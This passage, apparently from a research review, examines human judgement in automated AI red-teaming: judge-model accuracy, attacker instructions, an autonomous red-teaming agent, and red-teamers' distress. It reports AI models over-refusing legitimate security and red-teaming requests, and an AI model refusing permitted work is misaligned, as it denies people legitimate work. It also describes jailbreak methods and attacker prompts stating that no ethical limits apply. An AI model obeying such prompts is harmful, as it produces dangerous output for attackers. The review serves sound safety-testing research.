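They write that judge models work well for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech or explicit sexual content, but are less reliable in specialist fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. In several operations, the team asked specialists to assess responses that neither its own members nor a model could evaluate. This is useful testimony from very experienced people, but the paper gives no error rates.

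Later measurements support part of the claim. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), two PhD students in cybersecurity labelled conversations from automated attacks, and the researchers tested three judge models against the agreed labels for 279 of them. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a judge finds most of the violations and raises few false alarms. The best judge did fairly well, scoring 86%, but the other two made many mistakes and scored 66% and 62%. Errors were especially serious because the judge also guided the attacker during the conversation, so a wrong verdict could send the rest of an attack in the wrong direction.

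Microsoft's evidence on culture is more mixed. The team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that safeguards trained only in English worked surprisingly well in the other languages, but it hadn't established whether this holds for languages with less training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that testers need to redefine harm for different political and cultural settings, not just translate the prompts. High agreement between a judge model and its annotators wouldn't show that a definition of harm suits other settings, since the annotators might all share one country's norms.

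Emotional intelligence matters when a red-teamer has to imagine how a response would feel to a user. In long conversations with chatbots, the Microsoft team played distressed users, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked about self-harm. The team was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that give examples of acceptable and risky replies and rank the possible harm by severity.

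The psychosis study suggests that a judge model can do some parts of this work better than others. The model's agreement with the human consensus was nearly perfect, at 0.97, on whether a reply failed to refer the user to help, but only 0.34 on whether the reply "embellishes". Deciding whether a reply has added to someone's delusion takes more interpretation than spotting a missing referral.

#### People disagree too

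People also disagree with each other when judging harm. The two students in *ATTCK-R* agreed on whether a conversation contained a violation with a kappa of 0.73. The researchers found the line between mild and severe violations so subjective that they merged the two categories. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge model agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. The second figure comes from only 90 comparisons, so the difference could easily be chance. For a narrow question with a written rule, replacing one human annotator with a good judge model may reduce agreement very little.

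Clear rules seem to help people agree. In *JailMeter* (2026), three annotators applied a written criterion to responses from 11 kinds of jailbreak and reached a kappa of 0.86. This shows only that they applied the criterion consistently. The researchers take it to confirm that the criterion is objective, but people can consistently apply a poor one. For example, Amazon's annotators could all have agreed that an assistant had supplied code in reply to a malicious request, even if the code was harmless.

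Some disagreement is also worth keeping. Suppose two annotators from a country where cannabis is legal call a response harmless, and a third from a country where it is illegal calls it harmful. A majority vote labels the response "harmless" and loses the information that the answer depends on where the user lives. A judge model trained on that label would give the same label for users in both countries. Human disagreement is a reason to record who made each judgement and why, which a single automated score leaves out.

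#### Better judge models

Judge models have also improved since Microsoft published its lessons in January 2025. Many of the judges in these comparisons, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, were small or are now old, so the best models of late 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes. But the studies used different responses and different annotators, so comparing their figures wouldn't measure how fast judges are improving. To measure that, researchers would need to give successive models the same responses and compare their verdicts with specialists'.

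Even a better judge can miss a harm if it sees only one output at a time. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a test of an image generator with prompts that mentioned a secretary and a boss but not their genders. The team generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the people's genders by hand. Fifty pictures of a male boss and a female secretary would show a bias that is hard to see in a single picture. An automated judge that scores each image separately would miss it, and so would a person who saw only one.

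The user's intentions matter too. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the same harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker has worked to produce it. The response may be identical in both cases, so neither a person nor a judge model can distinguish them by reading only the response.

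## Instructions: what people still decide in an automated run

Before an automated run starts, people write or choose the definition of harm that a judge model will apply. They also choose the attacker's goals, the examples it should follow, how many attempts it gets and when it should stop. Someone who red-teams by hand makes the same choices but can change them partway through, for example when an odd reply points to a harm nobody had considered. An automated run usually repeats the original choices across hundreds or thousands of attacks, so a poor choice can affect every result.

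### How early choices affect the success rate

The choice of goals can make a model look unsafe when it isn't. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. Of the ten political requests, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. The comparison had listed them all as prohibited by that policy and reported success rates above 80% for them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A better attack program would only have raised these misleading rates.

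The number of attempts matters just as much. The same researchers sent the 160 requests unchanged to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each, with a setting that made its responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In the earlier comparison, single attempts without a jailbreak succeeded for 31% of requests, and the best of 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 attempts, reached 88%. The judges differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but repetition alone may achieve much of what a sophisticated jailbreak seems to.

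A stopping rule determines what a run can measure. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a testing system that starts with mild requests, escalates only after a refusal, and stops looking for a type of weakness once it has confirmed one case. This keeps costs down, but the run can't measure a success rate or count the different attacks that would work.

People often make these choices by default. Dataset builders who reuse an existing collection, for example, usually adopt its definition of harm too.

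### Instructions for people and for AI agents

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 published red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that their instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Some instructions just tell the attacker to make the model behave badly, while others name one risk and list its subcategories. Criteria for what counts as harmful are given for each category in some instructions and missing entirely from others. Two teams can therefore report testing the same system for the same harm after giving their attackers very different instructions.

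Instructions for people also tend to differ from those for AI agents.

| Part of the instructions | For people | For AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | States the objective | Often assigns a role, such as expert red-teamer |
| Rules of conduct | May forbid actions such as deleting data | Often say that no legal or ethical limits apply |
| Examples | Help people recognise a valid finding | Show a successful attack to imitate |
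| Evaluation | Usually comes after the attack | Often gives a score that guides the next attempt |
| Limits | Time, message length or number of turns | Number of queries or rounds |

The rules of conduct restrict people, who might damage a real system, but encourage AI agents to attack, because their safety training might make them refuse.

Because evaluation differs, the definition of harm matters more in automated runs. A person can pursue a strange reply that doesn't fit the definition, but an automated attacker that revises its prompts to raise a score will tend to abandon it. Whoever writes the scoring rule therefore also influences which attacks come next.

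The review covers only public material, and some organisations withhold their instructions to prevent misuse. The paper is also inconsistent about examples. It reports in one passage that many instructions for AI agents include them, but calls them rare in another.

### An experiment with 45 sets of instructions

Feffer and colleagues then tested whether instructions change the results. They started with five sets of instructions written for people. These came from Anthropic's crowdworker study, a Meta exercise on offensive language, the South Korean study of prejudice against regional universities, a penetration test and a public competition to attack AI agents.

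A language model rewrote each of five templates for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only physical harm, the middle version named loss of life, and the most detailed added instructions for making a particular poison as an example.

For each set, the small open model GLM-4.7-Flash wrote 100 attack prompts. The researchers used these against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. They refined the prompts with PAIR, an existing method in which the attacker rewrites a prompt based on the target's response and a score. A judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated the 20,812 usable responses from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

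| Property of the instructions | Low, short or absent | Medium | High, long or present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail about the harm | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |
| Length | 18.0% | 14.9% | 19.2% |
| Examples | 14.4% | – | 21.7% |
| Explicit definition of harm | 18.7% | – | 15.1% |

#### Level of detail

On average, the least and most detailed instructions had higher success rates than the middle ones, but only psychological harm followed this pattern, with rates of 20.7%, 16.0% and 22.7% from least to most detailed. For autonomy and physical harm, success fell with each increase in detail. A practitioner testing for physical harm therefore has no reason to expect that adding still more detail will reverse the drop.

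The researchers suggest that a broad instruction lets the attacker look for harms the target guards against poorly, while a detailed instruction may direct it to a harm the target guards against well. This fits the results for GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets. The attacker's success rate against it for physical harm fell from 13.9% to 5.1% when the instructions specified loss of life.

However, the autonomy instructions differed in subject as well as detail. The least detailed version concerned people's control over their own decisions, while the two more detailed versions concerned copyright. A difference in their results may therefore reflect how models treat copyright rather than how detail affects an attacker.

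#### Examples and definitions

Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition sets a boundary that may trigger refusals. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effects of examples and definitions from those of other differences between the five templates, because the researchers didn't add or remove either one. The Anthropic and competition templates already had examples, and the Meta and competition templates already had definitions.

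Under the Meta template, attackers also had to avoid clearly offensive wording and keep messages to 30 words. These limits could have reduced success whether or not the template defined harm. The penetration-test template had no examples and was meant for attacks on computer systems. When the target was a chatbot, the template produced prompts such as a request to check whether a roof hatch would open without a key.

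A second version of the experiment used a more capable commercial model to write the instructions and attacks. With the original analysis, neither examples (p = 0.083) nor definitions (p = 0.182) had a statistically significant effect. Both became highly significant after the researchers removed the adjustment for differences between templates because it overlapped with the effects they wanted to measure. That overlap is a real problem with only five templates, but without the adjustment, the apparent effects of examples and definitions may come from something else in the templates.

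Defining the harm in the instructions could be worthwhile even if it lowered the success rate. The judge model used the same general rubric for every response, whether or not the instructions defined the harm. If a definition led to fewer but more relevant successful attacks, the success rate would show only the drop in number. A team could test this by running otherwise identical instructions with and without a definition, then having people check which successful attacks concern the harm it wanted to study.

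#### How much the wording matters

The researchers conclude that instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of target model. In their statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplies the odds of success by 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target. If the success rate starts at 17%, changing the kind of harm would raise it to about 20%, and changing the target would raise it to about 21%.

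This near-tie depends on which targets the researchers compared. When they added a much better-protected commercial model, the typical effect of changing the target rose to a factor of about 5.7 (calculated from the published variance). Instructions are still worth improving because rewriting them takes almost no effort, but they made far less difference than how well the target was protected. Length, the strongest predictor in the main experiment, had no detectable effect on the commercial model when the researchers analysed it separately (p = 0.328).

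### Whether people would respond in the same way

All the attackers in the experiment were AI agents, so applying its results to human red-teamers is an inference. Feffer and colleagues draw on the *framing effect* in psychology, in which people respond differently to the same problem when its wording changes. But people and AI agents may respond to wording for different reasons. A definition that causes an AI attacker to refuse might help a crowdworker who isn't sure what to look for. A person can also ask the organisers what they mean.

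The experiment doesn't quite represent ordinary automated red-teaming either, because its instructions were adapted from ones for people. Some parts made little sense for an AI agent. For instance, the South Korean template referred participants to a card of strategy hints. The rewritten versions kept the reference but had only a placeholder for the card.

Some evidence suggests that instructions affect what people attack. For *STAR*, Google DeepMind researchers gave 225 people randomly generated instructions, which specified a rule to make the model break, how aggressively to try and sometimes a demographic group to target. In a sample of the 8,360 resulting conversations, about 42% fell into two clusters about gender and racial bias, compared with about 6% of a sample from Anthropic's study, where the instructions were much more open. The two studies used different people and models, so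 this isn't a controlled test of wording. The comparison also covers only the subjects people chose, not how often they succeeded.

If the instructions never mention a harm, finding no examples of it is weak evidence that the model is safe, whether the attacker is human or automated. Feffer and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the instructions with the results, or at least describing them when the exact text could help someone misuse a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists instructions and the number of attack rounds among the things that can change which risks a red team covers.

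### The Dreadnode agent

An operator can start an automated test with short instructions. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an AI agent built by their security firm, Dreadnode. The operator states a goal in plain language, and the agent assembles a test from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of altering a prompt and 130 scoring tools. It then writes the code, runs the attacks and reports the results. The operator can ask for a different method or a closer look at partial successes, so people direct the work mainly between automated runs.

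This removes a lot of programming, but somebody still has to supply the details that a short request leaves out. In Dreadnode's test of Meta's Llama Scout, the 68 goals came from the firm's own datasets, and the firm had also written the rules for ranking the results. A job advertisement in gendered language and a working ransomware program both received the maximum score of 1.0, because the score measures how fully the target complied. The firm's rules then ranked the ransomware as critical and the advertisement one level lower. An operator who accepts these defaults also accepts Dreadnode's judgement about which harms matter most.

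#### What the firm claims

Dheekonda and colleagues report that the agent carried out 674 attacks on Llama Scout in about three hours, with an 85% success rate and no human-written code. They say this kind of work previously took weeks.

The 85% success rate appears to be the 573 "findings" divided by the 674 attacks. But the same results list 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. At least 152 of the findings must therefore have been refusals, the same number that the system rated low severity. If only full jailbreaks count, the success rate is 59.5%.

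The time saving is plausible, but the researchers didn't time people doing the same work with older tools. The test also used only three attack methods and a few ways of altering prompts. The firm itself says a comprehensive assessment takes days.

#### When the assisting model refuses

In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda says that the model running the agent sometimes refuses legitimate red-teaming requests because it misclassifies them as harmful. Models with strong safeguards do this for subjects such as self-harm and chemical or biological weapons. Dreadnode therefore used a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI as both attacker and judge.

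The company that trained the assisting model has already made some of the operator's choices, without knowing what the operator wants to test. Amplio's users had a similar problem when its model refused their requests. In a large automated run, a refusal is easier to miss, and an operator who misses it could conclude that the target handles a harm safely when that harm was never tested.

#### No comparison with experts

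Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared the agent's choice of attacks with that of expert operators. Dheekonda, who also helped create Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit PyRIT, told Help Net Security that skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends heavily on context, and new kinds of attack with little history to draw on. This is an informed opinion rather than a measured result.

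The experts in OpenAI's test of GPT-Red did not choose their own goals. A useful comparison would let them choose, and would give the agent only a general request to find serious problems.

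## Skill, workload and distress in organisations

A red-teamer who finds a serious flaw usually has to persuade somebody else to fix it. *Organization Matters*, by Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li, describes how this works. The researchers interviewed 17 people in China and used the first two interviews to refine their questions, so most of their counts are out of 15. Of those 15, six worked at technology companies, two at outside red-teaming firms and two on government projects, and five were university researchers. Their average age was 26, and more than half had red-teamed for less than a year. Only two of the 17 were women.

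### Late tests and weak teams

Red-teaming usually came late in the product cycle. Eleven participants said it started after developers had built the software, and four said it started just before release. By then, fixing a basic flaw can mean redesigning the product and delaying its launch, so managers have a reason to prefer that such flaws go unfound.

One participant, who worked for an outside firm, said that on the fifth day of a test the boss hinted that the red team should let the *blue team*, the defenders, win. Another participant's team attacked weather software and paused the sensors connected to its AI system. Managers had at first liked the team's fake disaster reports, which they thought might work as publicity, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop.

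The defending teams also tended to be larger and more senior. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

Some red-teamers could test only what a regulator might punish. One received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, because regulators would target the least compliant. Automation could test a list of terms faster, but it wouldn't add harms missing from the list.

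These accounts come mostly from red-teamers, and managers might explain the same decisions differently. Some details reflect Chinese regulation, but red-teamers anywhere could find problems late, when they are expensive to fix.

### What red-teamers wanted from automation

Eleven of the 15 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they described as inaccurate, weak or unsuited to their needs. The paper appeared in November 2025, so these complaints may not apply to newer systems such as GPT-Red.

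One participant, who was collecting misinformation from the web to test a model, did find a use for AI. Convincing examples were scarce, so he had ChatGPT rewrite each one in several ways. His team adopted the method and, by his account, began to beat the blue team. He was also the participant whose boss wanted the blue team to win, so better attacks don't necessarily give a red team more power to get flaws fixed.

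Another participant, a researcher who used automated attacks himself, said that experts must do the "cold-start" in fields with no existing data or templates, by writing the first examples and principles, which developers can then use to train a tool. His argument is more convincing for judging harm than for wording attacks, since Perez and colleagues' model wrote its questions without expert examples. A developer testing a therapy chatbot, for example, still needs someone who knows which replies could hurt a patient.

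### The case for automation that supports people

People usually give three reasons for automating red-teaming: it saves time and money, spares people distress, and makes large-scale testing possible. In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) respond to each reason by naming something automation could put at risk. Their essay contains no new data and draws mainly on the history of content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a platform should remove.

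#### Proficiency

The essay's premise is that developers of automated red-teaming try to produce as many attacks as possible with as little human time as possible. Social media companies had a similar aim when they automated moderation. Moderators then had to work faster without more support, which contributed to high turnover and lawsuits. The essay adds that red-teaming needs human judgement, partly because there is no standard measure of success. It concludes that tools should be designed to make people more skilled rather than to minimise the time they spend. For example, a tool could train newcomers on material of gradually increasing severity, or generate variations of an expert's prompts.

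The moderation example shows what can happen when employers use automation to demand more work. Zhang, Suh and colleagues say only that early automation "potentially contributed" to the harm, and the example doesn't show that the software itself caused it. Their conclusion is still reasonable, because a tool that helps people learn is useful even if other tools do no harm.

#### Agency

Red-teaming can hurt the people who do it. It exposes them to disturbing content and tires them with repetitive work, and members of marginalised groups may be expected to keep drawing on painful experiences. Zhang, Suh and colleagues object to the common conclusion that programs should therefore take over. They argue that it leaves only two choices, fully manual or fully automated work, and that people who no longer take part can't oversee the process properly.

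The essay says that because the public saw content moderators mainly as victims, companies turned to automation instead of improving working conditions or making better use of moderators' expertise. Software that wrongly flags harmless posts, such as those on LGBTQ+ topics, can give moderators more to check. The essay recommends leaving obvious violations to software and subtle ones to people, perhaps with disturbing images redrawn in a less realistic style.

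The essay gives no figures for the extra checking, but the risk is realistic because a judge model's false alarms can outnumber real successes.

#### Adaptability

Testing many systems cheaply usually means using standard methods, which can miss harms that depend on a community's norms and politics. For example, automated moderation has removed permitted photographs of women breastfeeding, and Facebook's systems failed to detect hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. Zhang, Suh and colleagues therefore want people to examine particular cases alongside automated testing.

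They assume that large-scale methods rely on fixed attack strategies, which is no longer true of attackers such as GPT-Red. But GPT-Red pursues a goal it has been given and has no obvious way to discover that a harmless-looking phrase is an insult in one town, so the argument for local knowledge still holds.

### Does automation erode skill?

No published study seems to have followed red-teamers for long enough to show whether they become less skilled when a program does their work. The evidence from content moderation mostly concerns workload, working conditions and turnover. Organisations lose skilled people through turnover, but this is different from individuals becoming less skilled.

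The evidence from red-teaming is about how people gain skill. In Kim and colleagues' study, many participants struggled with failed prompts, then improved quickly after their first success. If people learn by practising, automating all the attacks could leave newcomers with little chance to learn. But people can also learn from AI help, as one practitioner in the Playground study found.

Researchers in nearby fields have written more about the danger that automation poses to people's skills. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that automating entry-level security work may remove the tasks beginners learn from. It quotes a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who worried that automated systems were relying on the skills of people who used to do the work by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites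 studies of medical training and software that found both deskilling (losing a skill) and "never-skilling" (never acquiring it).

Never-skilling, where people never acquire a skill, seems a more likely problem in red-teaming than losing skills, because many of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed were beginners. Losing some skills would matter little, because particular jailbreaks soon stop working. Never learning to recognise an unfamiliar harm would be worse. Researchers could test for this by training some newcomers with automated tools and others without, then several months later giving everyone a new target and no tools.

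### Distress among people who handle harmful outputs

In the summer of 2023, when AI red-teaming was still a new job, Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed, and interviewed 22 (*AURA*, 2024). Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did any red-teaming, often alongside other duties.

Participants described intrusive thoughts, poor sleep and constant alertness to danger. Some also described *moral injury*, the guilt or shame that can follow from acting against one's own values. One red-teamer had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how their authors used language. The researchers found that people could feel worse about themselves the better they were at making a model produce harmful output.

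The survey averages were less alarming. Participants rated their sleep between fair and good, at 3.46 out of 5, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. People who spent more hours a week with harmful content tended to sleep worse, but the correlation was about 0.36, so hours of exposure accounted for only 13% of the variation in sleep quality. Most participants were moderators or data labellers.

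Moral injury was also among the challenges that 14 content workers found least accurate when the researchers presented their findings in workshops. But only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, so the group may have had little experience of making models misbehave.

One interviewee said that getting used to harmful content could cloud a person's judgement, so hardening oneself isn't a complete solution either. Too much exposure could make someone worse at the job, as could too little practice.

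#### Measuring distress before and after

Kim and colleagues measured distress in 20 participants before and after a session in which they tried to draw out prejudice against their own group. Distress rose by an average of 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, a large effect. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less of their group, but their personal self-esteem didn't change measurably.

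Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that personal achievement was out of reach. But 14 said the session was too short, and most were willing to take part again. Many felt proud when an attack succeeded, even though the response hurt them. When an attack failed, they were often disappointed but relieved that the model hadn't insulted them.

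The researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so a less carefully screened group might have reacted worse. Because the study had no comparison group or follow-up, it can't show whether writing the attacks or reading the responses caused the distress, or how long it lasted.

#### Why writing an attack might be worse than reading one

Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming carries a risk that moderation doesn't, because red-teamers help create the harmful material. They call this *interactional labour*. Their evidence again comes from other occupations. For example, they cite studies finding that US veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after researchers accounted for how much violence the veterans had seen.

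Pendse and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character. The participants knew the character wasn't real but still showed signs of stress, even when it communicated only by text. This makes distress from red-teaming plausible, though getting a chatbot to write an insult is much milder than appearing to torture someone. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's red-teamers felt positive about their tasks. Some of the practitioners who tried the Playground found the work more enjoyable with AI help.

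### Less to write, more to review

If writing attacks is the most distressing part of red-teaming, automation should help. One red-teamer in the *AURA* interviews liked using a prepared list of prompts because they could think "I didn't come up with this". Third-person personas offer a similar distance, and a program that writes the attacks would probably offer more.

Feffer and colleagues warn that people who review the results of automated red-teaming are exposed to disturbing content much as people who red-team by hand are. AI agents wrote all the attacks in their experiment, but the researchers still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the output.

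In an invented example of how the work could change, a red-teamer first writes 20 attacks a day and reads every response. A program then takes over and makes 1,000 attacks a day. A judge model flags 150 of the responses, and 100 of those are harmful.

| Way of working | Attacks written by a person | Responses read | Harmful responses read |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| Automated, reading every flagged response | 0 | 150 | 100 |
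| Automated, reading one flagged response in ten | 0 | 15 | About 10 |

In the last row, the reviewer reads fewer responses than the person working by hand but sees about three times as many harmful ones, because the judge model has filtered out most of the harmless responses. Exposure therefore depends on both who writes the attacks and how much an employer asks people to review.

The red-teamers in the *AURA* survey spent a median of 15 hours a week with harmful content, while most participants overall spent 30 to 40. If red-teaming becomes mainly a reviewing job, red-teamers' weekly exposure could move closer to that of moderators. Several red-teamers already worried about growing workloads. Participants were less worried about losing their jobs, and some thought automation could never replace them, but they said this in 2023, long before GPT-Red.

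The material that automation leaves to people may also be more disturbing. Pendse and colleagues expect it to be the unusual content that automated methods handle badly. A participant in the *Organization Matters* interviews pointed out that people also have to label harmful content to train the tools that are supposed to protect people from it. Automation may protect a company's red-teamers while leaving the labelling to an outside contractor's staff.

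The limited evidence suggests that automation may reduce the guilt red-teamers feel about writing harmful requests while increasing their exposure to harmful responses. No study has measured both effects in the same people, and the balance will differ from person to person.

#### Who warns the reviewers

For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design online tasks such as red-teaming or labelling violent content. They found no shared standard for warning workers about distressing material. Designers relied on their own sense of what was harmful, and it was unclear whether they, the platform or their employer was responsible. Many also saw a trade-off between warning people and getting good data.

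In design sessions with 29 people for *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), workers, designers and platform representatives disagreed about what makes a good warning. Automated attacks could make warnings harder to write, because a designer may not know what the program has produced until somebody reads it.

### Who takes part and who is left out

The red-teamers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed rarely used research on the people their products might harm. When asked whom they were protecting, they gave vague answers, such as teenagers or the company's customers.

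In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues found that members of the public usually get to test systems only after a company has built them, and have little say in how it builds them. Their report, from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events.

Most of the practitioners interviewed thought red-teaming worked best shortly before release, when a product's purpose is clear and other checks are complete. Community exercises are easier to organise after release. One practitioner's team red-teamed only major releases, because red-teaming every small change would be slow and expensive.

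Ren and colleagues recommend starting much earlier, before changes become expensive. A company can follow both recommendations by testing more than once, and automation could make that affordable. But if the same few people set up every test, repeated testing won't bring in anyone else's knowledge.

Organisations also have reasons to mix insiders with outsiders. Singh and colleagues explain that people who know a system well have a better idea of where to look for failures, but may look only for familiar ones. One participant in Ren and colleagues' study had observed that red-teamers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to attack it in ways the defenders expected.

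Including the people most affected by a harm can improve a test but also puts more of the burden on them. One red-teamer in the *AURA* study didn't want "a team full of white guys" testing a feature, but worried about the long-term effect on people who repeatedly see insults about their own group.

Employers can also give unpleasant work to the people who seem least likely to refuse it. At one company in Ren and colleagues' study, the testers for AI-generated pornography were mostly men until some complained that the work was affecting their lives. A woman on the team said managers gradually moved the work to women, whom they considered more "stable", and eventually assigned it to every woman who joined.

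## Designing tools that support human judgement

A tool can raise the number of successful attacks without making its users any better at deciding what to test or what counts as harm. Most proposals for supporting these judgements come from the PersonaTeaming Playground and Amplio studies, which both involved experienced red-teamers. Neither study provides a controlled comparison with unaided work, because the Amplio study had no unaided condition and the Playground study's unaided session always came first. Most of the proposals are still untested.

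### Suggestions, personas and labels

Deng and colleagues want red-teaming tools to offer *provocations*, suggestions plausible enough to take seriously but unexpected enough to start a new line of thought. Writing assistants, by contrast, usually aim to produce text that the user will accept. A dial would let the user choose between realistic and speculative provocations. The idea of provocations comes from participants who found suggestions useful without following them. Their comments are decent evidence that such suggestions can help, but not that stranger ones would help more. In the Amplio study, strange results lowered people's ratings of the method that produced them. It is also unclear how a developer would measure a good provocation, since counting accepted suggestions would miss those that helped without being followed.

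Deng and colleagues also propose feedback in both directions between personas and mutations. Users would mark generated prompts as surprising or effective, and the tool would adjust the persona and later prompts accordingly. Four of the 11 participants had already revised personas by hand after reading the output. Many also wanted the tool to infer a persona's motives. P05, who had written a journalist persona, expected it to add goals such as exposing wrongdoing or protecting sources. Inferred motives may be stereotypes, but the main danger is that a tool that learns from users' marks will produce more of what they already like, much as automated attackers end up repeating one kind of attack. Leaving some suggestions unaffected by the marks would reduce this risk.

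A third proposal is to label each suggestion with the framing it uses, such as "professional legitimacy" or "narrative displacement" (moving the request into a story). Users could then reuse a framing deliberately, as a few participants already did without labels. But a label doesn't show that the framing made the target model comply, so the tool should also let users resend the request without the framing.

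### Provenance and coverage maps

*Provenance* is a record of where a prompt came from. For each generated prompt, Amplio shows the original prompt, the method, and the themes, second prompt or instruction that the user chose. One participant in *Exploring Empty Spaces* contrasted this with their company's synthetic data team, whose work they called a black box. Another could reread an instruction to find out why a result had gone wrong.

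These are opinions, and nobody tested whether provenance led to better decisions. Provenance also has limits as an explanation, since a participant who could see exactly which sliders they had moved still had no idea what effect moving them would have. The stronger argument for provenance may be that it helps a team separate the AI's contribution from the person's.

The evidence is somewhat stronger for maps of what a team has covered, because participants used Amplio's map to choose where to start. But the flattened map could mislead. When users drew an arrow between two prompts, the new prompts often landed away from the line, which confused some users. A grid of risk categories and attack styles is easier to interpret, since an empty cell means that no prompt has that pair of labels. However, the grid can't show a harm that nobody has named.

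One participant wanted to see what other people had written for the same dataset. A shared map of that work could reduce duplication, a problem none of the tools in these studies addresses directly. But people could also all choose the same obvious gap unless they can reserve areas.

### Local knowledge and live targets

Red-teamers in both studies asked for tools that use what their own teams know. An Amplio user wanted to load the company's risk categories, and three Playground users wanted examples from past incidents. Deng and colleagues add that a team could take personas from its marketing and user research instead of writing new ones. Lee and Kahng designed their tool around a team's written rules, partly for small companies and subject experts who have no red team.

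Two separate groups made similar requests, which makes the demand credible, but nobody has measured whether these links help people find more harms. The best objection is that past incidents draw attention to known problems, and a company's categories leave out whatever it has overlooked. Incident records may also contain private information, which is a concern if the tool runs on another firm's servers.

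Amplio didn't let users test prompts directly on the target model. The practical case for allowing this is strong, because people can't know how the model will respond to a prompt until they try it. But immediate results may encourage them to repeat whatever works, so a tool might show coverage beside the success count.

Playground user P11 also wanted the tool to highlight words likely to trigger a refusal, such as "firearm". Evidence from computer security suggests that this would be of limited help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined how three models from 2024 responded to 2,390 legitimate requests from a student cyber-defence competition. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. But those words, together with claims of authorisation, predicted refusals poorly, scoring 0.572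 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Embeddings, which capture meaning, scored 0.827. Replacing a highlighted word may therefore do little to prevent a refusal if the meaning stays the same.

### A human check on uncertain verdicts

Designers of a tool that includes human review have to choose which verdicts people check. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*. In their safety tests, a judge model assessed each response eight times, and the share of "safe" votes served as the confidence score. A person would read every response below a threshold score and a small random sample of those above it.

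The threshold moves whenever the person finds an unsafe response:

change in threshold = step size × (1 − *p* − *α*) ÷ *p*

Here *p* is the chance that a person would have read that response, and *α* is the share of unsafe responses that the team allows to escape review. Suppose *α* is 10% and people spot-check 5% of confident verdicts. An unsafe response found in a spot check then represents about 20 unsafe responses, 19 of which escaped review. The team allows 2 of those 20 to escape, so the threshold rises by 17 steps, one for each excess escape. People read every response below the threshold, so finding an unsafe one there lowers the threshold by only 0.1 steps.

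On SORRY-Bench, a set of 7,040 responses with human labels, the share of unsafe responses that escaped review stayed close to the chosen limit. On StrongREJECT, which has 1,361 responses and includes jailbreaks designed to fool automated judges, two of the three versions of the method slightly exceeded the limit. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most of the other proposals. However, the limit applies to all harms together, so a tool could meet it while missing nearly every case of a rare harm.

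The random sample matters because, as *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) points out, a judge model can be wrong even when its confidence is high. The system in that paper lets a judge with low confidence search the web before it passes a case to a person, which could help with questions of accuracy. Disagreement between judges may be another warning sign. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two judge models gave attack success rates that differed by about 30% on two of the targets.

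Gibbs and colleagues assume that the human reviewer is always right, and for red-teaming this is the weakest part of their method. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that combining several people's labels into one can make AI judges appear to match or surpass humans. In a fairer comparison, people did better than the AI judges overall on all three benchmarks. A tool should therefore send disputed cases to several people and keep each person's answer.

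The method also gives people a higher concentration of unpleasant material to read. About 30% of the SORRY-Bench responses were unsafe. Even with a perfect judge, people would have to read at least 27% of all the responses to catch at least 90% of the unsafe ones, and everything they read would be unsafe.

### Conflicts between the proposals

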